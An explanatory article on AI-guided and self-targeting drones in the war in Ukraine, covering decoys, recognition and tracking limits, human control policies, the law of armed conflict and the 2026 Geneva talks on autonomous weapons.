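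Both armies were still using decoys in 2026. *Без права на ошибку* (2026), an August article in the Russian state newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, described a drone operator looking at several apparent targets, only two of them real. The others included heat sources, a vehicle made of plywood and canvas, and false radio emitters. If six objects looked equally convincing and two were real, a crew that chose at random would waste two drones out of three on average.

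In November, UNN reported that Russian forces were building fake firing positions with dummy soldiers to distract Ukrainian machine-vision drones, and Miller (2026) also reported the dummies in *Russia ‘uses dummy soldiers’ to fool Ukrainian drones*. In early December, Defense Express' *Russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* described a dummy launcher left in plain view near much better-hidden equipment. A crew that stops searching when it finds the obvious launcher may miss the real one.

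These reports show that armies think decoys are worth building, but not how often decoys work. The reports also cover only decoys that somebody recognised as fake. A crew that destroys a convincing decoy may record a destroyed launcher and never learn of the mistake.

Decoys might fool automated classifiers, but Édouard Maurin, whose company develops decoys, describes this effect as "my proposal, not an observed result" in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (2026). Maurin founded the company after serving in the fighting at Pokrovsk. He thinks a new decoy may work only until the enemy trains its software on confirmed examples. Even a decoy that the software rejects could use up computing time or an analyst's attention.

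Better recognition does not help with every kind of guidance. Once a pilot has marked an inflatable tank, terminal guidance can follow it as easily as a real one. If the link then fails, the pilot cannot call off the attack, even after noticing that the tank is fake. Decoys therefore probably still deceive both people and software, though any one design may not work for long.

### Why is a tank easier to classify than a person?

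Software can distinguish a tank from a lorry by its tracks, turret and long gun, which stay the same whatever the crew is doing. A soldier and a civilian have the same basic shape, so the software has to tell them apart by clothing, equipment and behaviour.

People also take up few pixels. In the FPV picture described earlier, which is 720 pixels wide with a 90-degree view, a lorry 7 m long spans about 25 pixels at 100 m, while a person 50 cm wide spans fewer than two. At 20 m, the person spans nine pixels and a white cloth 30 cm across spans about five, but a drone flying at 100 km/h is then only 0.7 seconds from impact.

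Sharper cameras would prevent only some targeting errors, because a system can label an object correctly without establishing whether it should be attacked. According to CSIS, the Ukrainian guidance system ZIR has separate labels for infantry, civilian cars, minivans and lorries. The label "civilian car" identifies the type of vehicle but not who is inside, and soldiers in this war also travel in ordinary cars and vans. The label "infantry" doesn't distinguish a soldier who is fighting from one who is badly wounded or trying to surrender.

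A picture alone may not show which side soldiers are on, as one of Maurin's experiences illustrates. In January 2025, his unit did not know whether Ukrainian or Russian soldiers held a trench at Kotlyne, near Pokrovsk. He knew the Russians were listening, so he made a radio call pretending to be in the trench. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two people come out of a bunker with a third, who was unarmed. Maurin concluded that the two were Russian soldiers coming to check the trench, apparently with a prisoner.

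A person detector might have correctly marked all three as people. To recognise the third as a prisoner, it would have needed to detect that this person had no weapon, and even that was not proof. Maurin also knew about the fake call and why somebody might come out to investigate, neither of which was in the image.

Lying still is just as ambiguous. A Ukrainian drone battalion calls Russian soldiers who play dead "opossums", according to ArmyInform's *“Ostrich”, “Opossum”, “Mushroom”* (2026). A drone that ignored everyone who lay still would be easy to evade, while one that attacked them could kill soldiers too badly wounded to move.

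More training data may not fix this, because each image needs a correct label. Someone labelling a video can usually see that a vehicle is a tank, but may be unable to tell whether a motionless soldier was hurt or hiding. A model can learn to detect a white flag or raised hands but will still miss people who surrender in other ways. False signals also make real ones harder to trust. The Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* argues that machine classification complicates the ban on perfidy, which means pretending to have protected status in order to attack.

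### When the tracker loses the target

After recognising a moving vehicle, the software must also follow it. A Ukrainian drone manufacturer quoted by Stepanenko in May 2025 said that quadcopters with machine vision had trouble following moving targets, and called the technology "raw". The Lancet that locked on to an armoured vehicle and then hit a pile of debris is another example, though the footage does not show why the software steered it away.

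A slow processor makes such mistakes more likely. At two frames a second, a lorry crossing in front of the drone at 60 km/h moves more than 8 m between frames, which is farther than its own length. The software then has to search a much larger area than it would at 30 frames a second, and is more likely to mistake a similar-looking patch of road or vegetation for the lorry.

Trees cause the same problem even with a fast processor. A lorry that disappears behind them for one second is 17 m farther along when it comes out. Software can use the lorry's last known speed to predict where it will reappear, but the driver may have braked or turned.

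According to CSIS, VGI-9 can hit vehicles moving at up to 80 km/h and ZIR can engage them at up to 64 km/h. These figures do not show how often the systems succeed at those speeds, or whether the vehicle was crossing the drone's path or driving away from it. A crossing vehicle is harder to hit because the drone has to keep correcting its course.

### Drones that never reach the target

The HX-2, an attack drone made by the German company Helsing, hit its target in only five of 14 cases in Ukraine, according to a Ukrainian document sent to the German defence ministry and reported by Militarnyi, citing *WELT*. The reported causes included unstable video, limited ability to acquire targets and touch controls that forced operators into risky manoeuvres. Russian air defences did not cause most of the misses.

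In separate front-line tests reported by Bloomberg, only 25 percent of Helsing's HX-2 drones were able to launch, and three sources blamed mechanical problems with the catapult. Others said jamming cut the links to operators, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems* (2026).

Helsing disputes the reports of a high failure rate at take-off and says the HX-2's hit rate was consistently close to 100 percent in trials in Germany, Britain and Kenya. Fourteen cases are too few for a precise estimate, and the true hit rate could plausibly be from about 16 to 61 percent. Even the top of that range is far below 100 percent, so something about the front, the drones or the way crews used them was very different from the trials.

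This result is not a reliable measure of AI guidance. A German defence ministry presentation from November 2025 said that Helsing's drones for Ukraine lacked the AI components for terminal guidance, navigation and target acquisition, Kyiv Post reports. If the 14 cases involved such drones, the result mainly shows how they performed without the promised software. By July 2026, Germany had awarded Helsing another contract, according to DW.

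A working drone can still hit an obstacle, as the Molniya in Zaporizhzhia did when it crashed into a wall.

### When the information is out of date

At Kotlyne, the Ukrainians' information about the trench was too old to trust, and soldiers were due to occupy it the next day. A map marker showing it as Ukrainian would have been wrong. An automated system that relied on outdated markers might treat Russian soldiers as friendly, or attack Ukrainians who had just retaken a position. Losing access to satellite images would make such mistakes more likely in places drones rarely reach.

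Even with a faster recognition model, someone has to check an old marker's location again before treating it as current. Maurin's unit did so with a radio call and a drone that was already overhead.

### Which limits have eased since 2025?

Following vehicles has become much easier for drones. The complaint that the technology was "raw" dates from May 2025. By late 2026, Ukrainian drones were hitting hundreds of supply lorries a month, many with AI guidance. Ukraine's defence ministry says the country's recognition software now also works at night. Developers could improve both tracking and recognition with more images and better processors.

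Other limits persist because the necessary information is missing. A camera cannot show a gun hidden completely under leaves, and an image may not show whether a person lying still is wounded. Unfamiliar appearances also remain a problem because developers cannot collect pictures of a new disguise until somebody has used it. Fog's current effect is harder to judge because the detailed reports from Pokrovsk are a year old. Small drones may have better thermal cameras now, but thick fog can block those too.

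### Fibre-optic drones

Drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable avoid many of these problems because a pilot watches the video until impact. The pilot can look closely at a suspected decoy and turn the drone away if someone raises their hands.

The range of fibre-optic drones depends on the length of the cable. The Institute for the Study of War reported in October 2025 that Russian forces were attaching cables to cheap Molniya drones, probably to field more fibre-optic drones quickly. One Russian military blogger claimed a range of 20 km, while another said developers had fitted a 40 km cable. If a kilometre of cable weighs 100 g, a 40 km spool adds 4 kg, more than the 3 kg warhead on a V2U.

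| | Fibre-optic drone | Drone with AI terminal guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Range | Limited by the cable; 20 to 40 km claimed for the Molniya-2 | Not limited by the guidance; up to about 200 km reported for the Hornet |
| Extra cost | Rises with every kilometre of cable | $50 to $100 for a cheap module |
| Effect of jamming | None on the link to the pilot | Little after lock-on |
| Main weaknesses | Snagged or broken cable, extra weight, lower speed | Poor visibility, wrong object, lost target |
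| Pilot's control | Until impact, if the cable holds | May end when the radio link fails |

A fibre-optic drone also needs one pilot for the whole flight. A Hornet operator can supervise several drones during a mission, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI*. Fibre-optic drones therefore suit short attacks that require a person to examine the target closely, while AI guidance is more useful for hunting lorries along distant roads. A drone could have both, with the software taking over if the cable broke.

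### Nets, cages and interceptors

Jamming has no effect on a fibre-optic drone's control link, and little effect on a drone that has already locked onto its target. Kostiuk and colleagues found that armies have therefore returned to physical defences. However a drone is controlled, a net over a road can catch its propellers, and a metal cage can set off its warhead before it touches a vehicle.

Russian crews first loaded their lorries with logs for protection. Both sides later added cages, nets and spikes to their vehicles, and some Russian tanks became "turtle tanks", covered by large metal shells, as Newdick describes. This protection adds weight and can block the crew's view. A second drone may also still succeed after the first fails, as in the Bumblebee attack of April 2025.

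Interceptor drones can destroy an attacker before it arrives, and their low price makes decoys less useful to Russia. According to Maurin, Russia sends unarmed Gerbera and Parodiya drones alongside its armed Shaheds. A radar-reflecting lens makes them look like Shaheds on radar, and according to media reports they make up about half of the drones in Russian attacks. Each decoy costs less than $10,000, while a Western air-defence missile costs at least several hundred thousand dollars.

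Ukraine's Sting interceptor costs $2,500. If every shot hit, shooting down 50 decoys would cost $125,000 with Stings and $25 million with missiles at $500,000 each. Ukraine can therefore afford to fire a Sting at a drone without knowing whether it is armed, as long as it has enough interceptors and crews.

Crews still have to find the drone first. Radio detectors miss fibre-optic and autonomous drones, so defenders need radar, microphones or people watching the sky. Fog also makes it harder for interceptor pilots to see the target.

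## Who decides to strike, and what does the law require?

According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, a human operator makes the final decision on whether to attack and which target, even if software finds the target and steers the drone. Russia also says people must keep control of autonomous weapons, but it wants each country to choose how. The law of war applies to every attack, whatever either country's policy allows.

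### Ukraine's policy in practice

UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* (August 2026) reports that the ministry's rules forbid fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify targets in the final stages of an interception. It also reports that Ukraine has no official policy or framework for deploying autonomous weapons. Both can be true if the ministry has working rules for crews but the government has never adopted a general policy. The rules may change, since officials have discussed relaxing them for attacks on people.

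Most known Ukrainian attacks fit the policy, including those of the Azov Corps, whose operators choose the targets themselves.

But the operator's "final decision" may come well before impact. A drone that locks on from 400 m at 100 km/h takes about 14 seconds to reach its target, and a cyclist riding at 15 km/h covers 60 m in that time. If the link fails just after lock-on, nobody can call off the attack when the cyclist appears near the target.

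Ukraine's tests of self-targeting drones in Crimea are harder to reconcile with the policy. A test in occupied territory can kill people, even if the ministry argues that it is not normal use. The ministry also offers its training data for drones that search an assigned area and detect targets by themselves, so it seems to be preparing for weapons that its current rules forbid.

### What can the operator still change?

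The table compares a drone that has ordinary terminal guidance with a self-targeting drone that has no antenna, like the Molniyas in Zaporizhzhia.

| Stage | What the operator can do with terminal guidance | What the operator can do with a self-targeting drone |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Choose the area and the weapon, or refuse the mission | Choose the route, place, time and types of object, or refuse the mission |
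| Search | Look at any object, wait or turn back | Nothing |
| Selection | Approve or reject the particular object | Nothing |
| Final approach with a working link | Correct the aim and, on some systems, break off | Does not apply |
| Final approach without a link | Nothing | Nothing |

The pilot of the first drone approves a strike on an object visible on the screen, while the crew of the second approves a strike on whatever matches a description, such as "a propane tank near this point", and cannot know which tank that will be.

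Some drones fall between the two. A Hornet's software marks vehicles, and one operator can supervise several Hornets. If four Hornets each present one target a minute, the operator has 15 seconds for each target, including the time to switch between pictures.

### Is approval the same as control?

Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that the human in the loop is an illusion, because operators are under constant pressure to defer to the speed and authority of AI. The pressure to defer is more plausible than his further claim that an operator who overrules the software changes nothing in the end, even when the operator is right. An operator who correctly rejects a target may save someone's life.

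Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for excessive trust in automated advice. In flight-simulator experiments since the 1990s, people with an automated aid have missed problems it did not flag and followed its wrong advice even when their other instruments contradicted it. A drone operator who sees a frame labelled "enemy vehicle" could similarly ignore what lies outside the frame and trust the label even if it is wrong.

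None of that evidence comes from this war. Hoskins was giving an opinion, and no one has published a measurement of how often Ukrainian or Russian operators approve a wrong suggestion. The approval rate alone would not show whether operators check the software's suggestions. If software marks 100 objects, 90 of them correctly, an operator who approves everything without looking will be right 90 times, and only the ten errors would reveal the lack of checking. An army could test for this by slipping known decoys into training videos and counting how many its operators reject.

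Crews have reason to check that a launcher is real, because a drone wasted on a plywood one costs money and earns no points if reviewers spot the mistake. They have less reason to check whether a soldier lying in a field is too badly wounded to fight.

### Russia's policy

In a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, Russia called human control an important constraint on autonomous weapons but said states could exercise it "by means other than direct control". Its examples include reliable design, testing in a real operating environment, and limits on target types, area and duration. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and other supporters of new rules use the phrase "meaningful human control", which Russia rejects as political rather than legal.

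Part of this argument is reasonable. A weapon that can attack only warships, for ten minutes, in an otherwise empty stretch of sea may be under tighter human control than a drone whose operator approves a strike on a blurred shape every few seconds.

The Molniya drones in Zaporizhzhia do not seem to meet Russia's own standard. In its submission, Russia said that an operator or a higher-level control system should be able to intervene and deactivate such a weapon, and recommended that an operator monitor it continuously. Investigators found no antenna for communicating with an operator, so no operator could have monitored or deactivated the drones after launch.

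Russia might reply that the Molniya falls outside its definition, which covers only fully autonomous unmanned systems "other than ordnance" that work without any involvement of an operator. A drone that explodes on its target is arguably ordnance, and people programmed its route. But if the definition excludes all such drones, Russia's commitment to human control applies to very few of the weapons in this war.

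### How the law treats a weapon that selects its target

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, has three main rules for attacks: distinction, proportionality and precautions. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) sets out the ICRC's view of how these rules apply to autonomous weapons, defined as those that select and attack targets without human intervention after activation. The paper does not cover ordinary drones with terminal guidance, because locking on to a target that a person has already chosen does not by itself make a weapon autonomous under this definition. The crews of these drones must still follow the same three rules.

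The user of an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will strike, or when. The ICRC therefore argues that the attack begins when a person activates the weapon. At that moment, the person must be satisfied that any strike it might make, anywhere in the area and at any time while it operates, would be lawful.

Lawyers disagree about when an attack begins. The ICRC's answer makes more sense for a drone with no link to its operator, because if the attack began only when the software found a target, no person would still be involved to judge whether it was lawful.

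### Distinction

Attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian objects. They must also spare soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. If attackers doubt whether a normally civilian object is being used for military purposes, Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires them to presume that it is not.

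With terminal guidance, the pilot applies this rule before locking on. Locking onto a working Russian howitzer is lawful, but the software adds the risk that the drone will switch to something else, as one Lancet did. That risk hardly affects civilians if the howitzer is on an empty road. If it is beside a queue of civilian cars, a pilot who knows that the tracker often loses its target might be acting unlawfully by using it.

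A petrol station is normally a civilian object. It could become a military objective if army vehicles refuelled there, but the published accounts of the strike on 6 July report no such use. Kramer describes the pumps and propane tanks Russia has been aiming at in Zaporizhzhia as civilian objects. If that is right, and the Russians who chose the station had no good reason to think otherwise, the attack was unlawful, as it would have been if a pilot had steered the drone into the tank by hand.

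Autonomy can make an attack unlawful even when the intended target is lawful. Suppose the drone had instead been sent to an army fuel depot, a lawful target. If it searches for propane tanks, it might choose one behind a house. According to the ICRC, activating an autonomous weapon without knowing what else could trigger it is an indiscriminate attack.

Confining the drone's strikes to a small area around the depot would remove much of this danger. The additional wrong in using an autonomous drone would therefore be releasing it without limiting what it could strike. It is unclear whether the Russian crew set such a limit on 6 July.

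### Proportionality

An attack on a lawful target is still illegal if the attacker should expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The test depends on what the attacker could foresee, not on how many people died. Meeting this test does not make an attack on a civilian object lawful, however few deaths the attacker expects.

The pilot of a drone with terminal guidance can check the surroundings until lock-on. Little is likely to change on an empty road in the 14 seconds after that, but in a busy street the pilot has to allow for people who may walk into range of the explosion.

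If army vehicles had been refuelling at the station, Russian planners would have had to weigh the value of stopping them against the danger to customers and staff, including from a propane fire. They would have had to make that judgment before launch, and a drone that flies 40 km at 100 km/h arrives 24 minutes later, when the station may be empty or a bus may be at the pumps. The published findings do not suggest that the software checked for people. Under the ICRC's approach, the planners would have had to allow for the largest number of people they could reasonably foresee being there.

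### Precautions

Attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm, and cancel the attack if it becomes clear that it would be unlawful. "Feasible" means practically possible given the circumstances, including military ones.

A crew knows before lock-on that it may lose the link and be unable to cancel the strike, so it has to look for civilians earlier or choose another weapon. Near occupied houses, the law may require the crew to use a fibre-optic drone if one is available and can reach the target. No fibre-optic drone can reach a road 100 km behind the front.

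The ICRC applies the same reasoning to autonomous weapons. If an attacker could feasibly have used a weapon that allowed precautions, it cannot excuse their absence by saying that the weapon it chose made them impossible. In Kramer's account, Tetiana Bubynets fled before the drone exploded. A pilot with a working video link might have seen her and steered the drone away.

Russia also had piloted drones, though jamming might have ruled out radio-controlled ones. Even with jamming, its planners could have chosen a time when fewer people were likely to be at the station. If safer options were feasible, failing to use them would have been a separate violation, even if the station had been a lawful target.

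### Who is responsible?

In its submission, Russia places responsibility for using an autonomous weapon on the official who assigns its mission and orders its use. In the Zaporizhzhia case, that points first to whoever chose the petrol station as the target, because the software did not make that decision. Deliberately attacking a civilian object is a war crime. Senior commanders may also be responsible if they knew about such attacks and did nothing to prevent or punish them.

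Programmers can share the responsibility. Ukrainian officials say somebody trained the system to recognise propane tanks, a much more unusual target than armoured vehicles. If the programmers knew that crews would use it against petrol stations in a city, they may have assisted in a crime. That is harder to argue if they built a general recognition program and somebody else chose what it should find.

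The Russian submission says manufacturers are also responsible for their decisions. A company that builds an attack drone for a purpose it knows is unlawful is much more directly involved in the crime than Nvidia, which makes general-purpose computers. Nvidia's position could be harder to defend if it knowingly supplied a company building such drones, but there is no evidence of that.

A state is responsible for violations by its armed forces and may owe compensation, even if nobody can identify the guilty person. This matters most when no individual intended the harm. Suppose a commander sends a drone that selects its own targets after army lorries on a road that the army has closed to civilians, and it hits a civilian bus. The commander may not have meant to attack civilians, and the programmer may never have heard of the road. A criminal case would depend largely on what each knew about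 the drone's error rate and about who still used the road. If the attack was unlawful, the state would be responsible even if neither was convicted.

Evidence is another difficulty. When a drone has no link to its operator, the only record of the target its software selected may be on an onboard computer that the explosion destroys.

### The case against weapons that select people

The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic fighting in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law. A soldier can go from lawful target to protected person within seconds, and states have not agreed on a single sign of surrender. Belgium and France interpret a white flag as an intention to surrender, while Canada and the United States interpret it as an intention to negotiate. A soldier putting down a rifle may look much the same to a sensor as one about to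 raise it. An army that used large numbers of drones unable to recognise surrender or serious wounds might leave no survivors, which could violate the ban on refusing quarter.

The ICRC also objects on ethical grounds to removing human judgement from decisions over life and death. This objection would still apply if the software made no more mistakes than soldiers do, because nobody would have considered whether this particular person should die. Defenders of such weapons can reply that a gun crew shelling a tree line rarely knows whom it will kill. But the crew has at least chosen that place at that moment, whereas a self-targeting drone may strike somewhere its user never considered.

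Mines are a closer comparison. The ICRC calls them rudimentary autonomous weapons, because the victim's presence or touch sets them off. In 1997 a large majority of states banned mines designed to be triggered by a person, after milder restrictions had failed to protect civilians. They did not ban anti-vehicle mines, and the ICRC wants the rules for drones to make a similar distinction.

In August 2026 the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people. It would allow other autonomous weapons to attack only "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, military radars and warships. The status of these objects rarely changes, unlike that of a lorry that carries soldiers and later civilian goods. The draft international text at the time contained neither limit, though earlier versions had included the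 second.

These limits would not affect terminal guidance, but they could affect Ukraine's campaign against Russian supplies if its drones began choosing their own targets. Russian forces move supplies in ordinary vans as well as army lorries, and the ICRC warns that a weapon programmed to target utility trucks used by soldiers could easily attack similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians. This mistake is most likely on the supply roads, where self-targeting drones would also be most useful to Ukraine.

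### Would drones with cameras spare more civilians than shells?

Kramer reports that some experts argue armies should be required to use AI in their weapons. A drone with a camera can respond to what is at the target, while an unguided shell cannot. Russia similarly argues that autonomous weapons avoid errors caused by an operator's mental or physical state and can reduce accidental strikes on civilians.

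Comparing self-targeting drones with shells is fair when the target is a gun in a village, because several shells may land some distance from the gun, while one drone with a small warhead may be enough to destroy it. But in this war the alternative to a self-targeting drone is often a piloted one, which also has a camera. A camera protects civilians only if a person or software uses the picture to call off an attack, and software that detects only lorries would attack one surrounded by children.

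The argument is strongest for software that can stop an attack but cannot start one. A pilot would choose the target, and if the drone then lost its link to the pilot, it would turn away if it detected a person beside the target. This would add a safeguard while leaving the choice of target to the pilot. Armies might resist such software because enemy soldiers could protect a vehicle by standing next to it.

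The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* page on military AI says these technologies often increase the risks to civilians instead of making battlefields safer. The war offers some support for this. The Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026) reports that short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in 2025, a total 120 percent higher than in 2024. It also describes Russian crews deliberately hunting civilians with fibre-optic drones, which gave them a clear picture and full control.

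People piloted most short-range drones, so these figures do not test autonomous weapons, and part of the rise may reflect the growing number of drones. The figures do show that precision does not protect civilians from an operator who wants to kill them. They also suggest that a human in the loop is not a sufficient safeguard, because a person can order an unlawful attack as well as refuse one.

A better test would compare civilian deaths per attack for shells, piloted drones and self-targeting drones used against similar targets. Too few attacks by self-targeting drones have been documented to make that comparison.

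### The argument from survival

Ukraine is fighting an invader that hunts its drone pilots and has probably already used self-targeting drones. A drone that needs no pilot during the attack could save Ukrainian lives and would be very hard to jam. If Russia alone used such drones, Ukraine might lose soldiers and territory because of its restraint.

Despite his doubts about human control, Hoskins told UNITED24 Media that a country facing an existential threat "will use whatever means possible". That prediction is convincing, but it does not justify every means. The law of war binds defenders as well as invaders, and its rules already take military needs into account. If a threat to a country's survival overrode those rules, any government that believed it faced one could ignore them, and civilians would lose their protection in the wars where they need it most.

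The argument from survival is much stronger when it is limited to interceptors that pick out Shahed drones by themselves. These would protect cities by attacking weapons in the air, not people on the ground, and even the ICRC's proposed limits on target types would allow them, although falling wreckage could still hurt someone. Survival is a weaker reason to release drones that select people, because Ukraine already has piloted drones that can attack soldiers near the front. The hardest case is a Russian assault under jamming so heavy that piloted drones fail. Commanders would then have to weigh their own soldiers' lives against the risk of killing people who were surrendering, though fibre-optic drones would often give them another option.

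### The decision in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

On 21 November 2026 the members agreed to "elaborate" a possible international accord on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). A group of government experts will draft it in 2027 and 2028. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the members put off deciding whether it will be legally binding.

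Around 100 countries wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). The United States wanted voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law covers these weapons. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed negotiating a treaty.

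In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) reports that at about 2 a.m. the draft still said states would "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3.30 a.m. "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, but the conference president, Julien Thöni, confirmed part of the account. In The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), he says some countries objected to the word "negotiate" and settled on "elaborate". He also expects the coming work to identify which weapons states can forbid and which they can only regulate.

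The Swiss government called the result a significant step forward, while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it a watered-down mandate. The experts now have a deadline for producing a text, which is some progress. But Russia or the United States can still block a binding protocol in 2028, and the decision places no new limits on either army in Ukraine.

Attacking a civilian petrol station is already illegal. A treaty that included the ICRC's limits would also forbid a drone that searches for propane tanks, even when the station is supplying an army, because a propane tank is not a military objective by nature. Investigators could then establish a violation from the drone's target list without proving what its crew knew about the station.

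### Zelenskyy's warning

President Zelenskyy told the United Nations in September 2026 that the war in Ukraine and all other current wars should end before AI starts making life-and-death decisions on the battlefield. He said there was a real possibility that AI could start doing so as soon as 2027, according to *Volodymyr Zelensky a déclaré à l'ONU que la guerre en Ukraine* on the French technology site Developpez.com. NPR also reported the warning.

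If he meant drones that pick their own targets, the Molniya suggests his date was too late. AI could also start to lead decisions in headquarters, where software might propose which targets to attack, in what order and with which weapons. *Ukraine's defense AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* (Hunder, 2026) reports that the head of Ukraine's defence AI programme expects an advantage for the side whose system has more data, interprets it better and "proposes solutions". SPECTR, the Ukrainian ministry's chatbot, could become such a system.

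Software that advises commanders on targets would not break a rule that a person must approve every attack. The Geneva talks may not cover it either, because they concern weapons that select and attack targets, and the ICRC's legal paper explicitly excludes advisory software. A commander would still be legally responsible for each approved attack, but might have only a few seconds to consider it.
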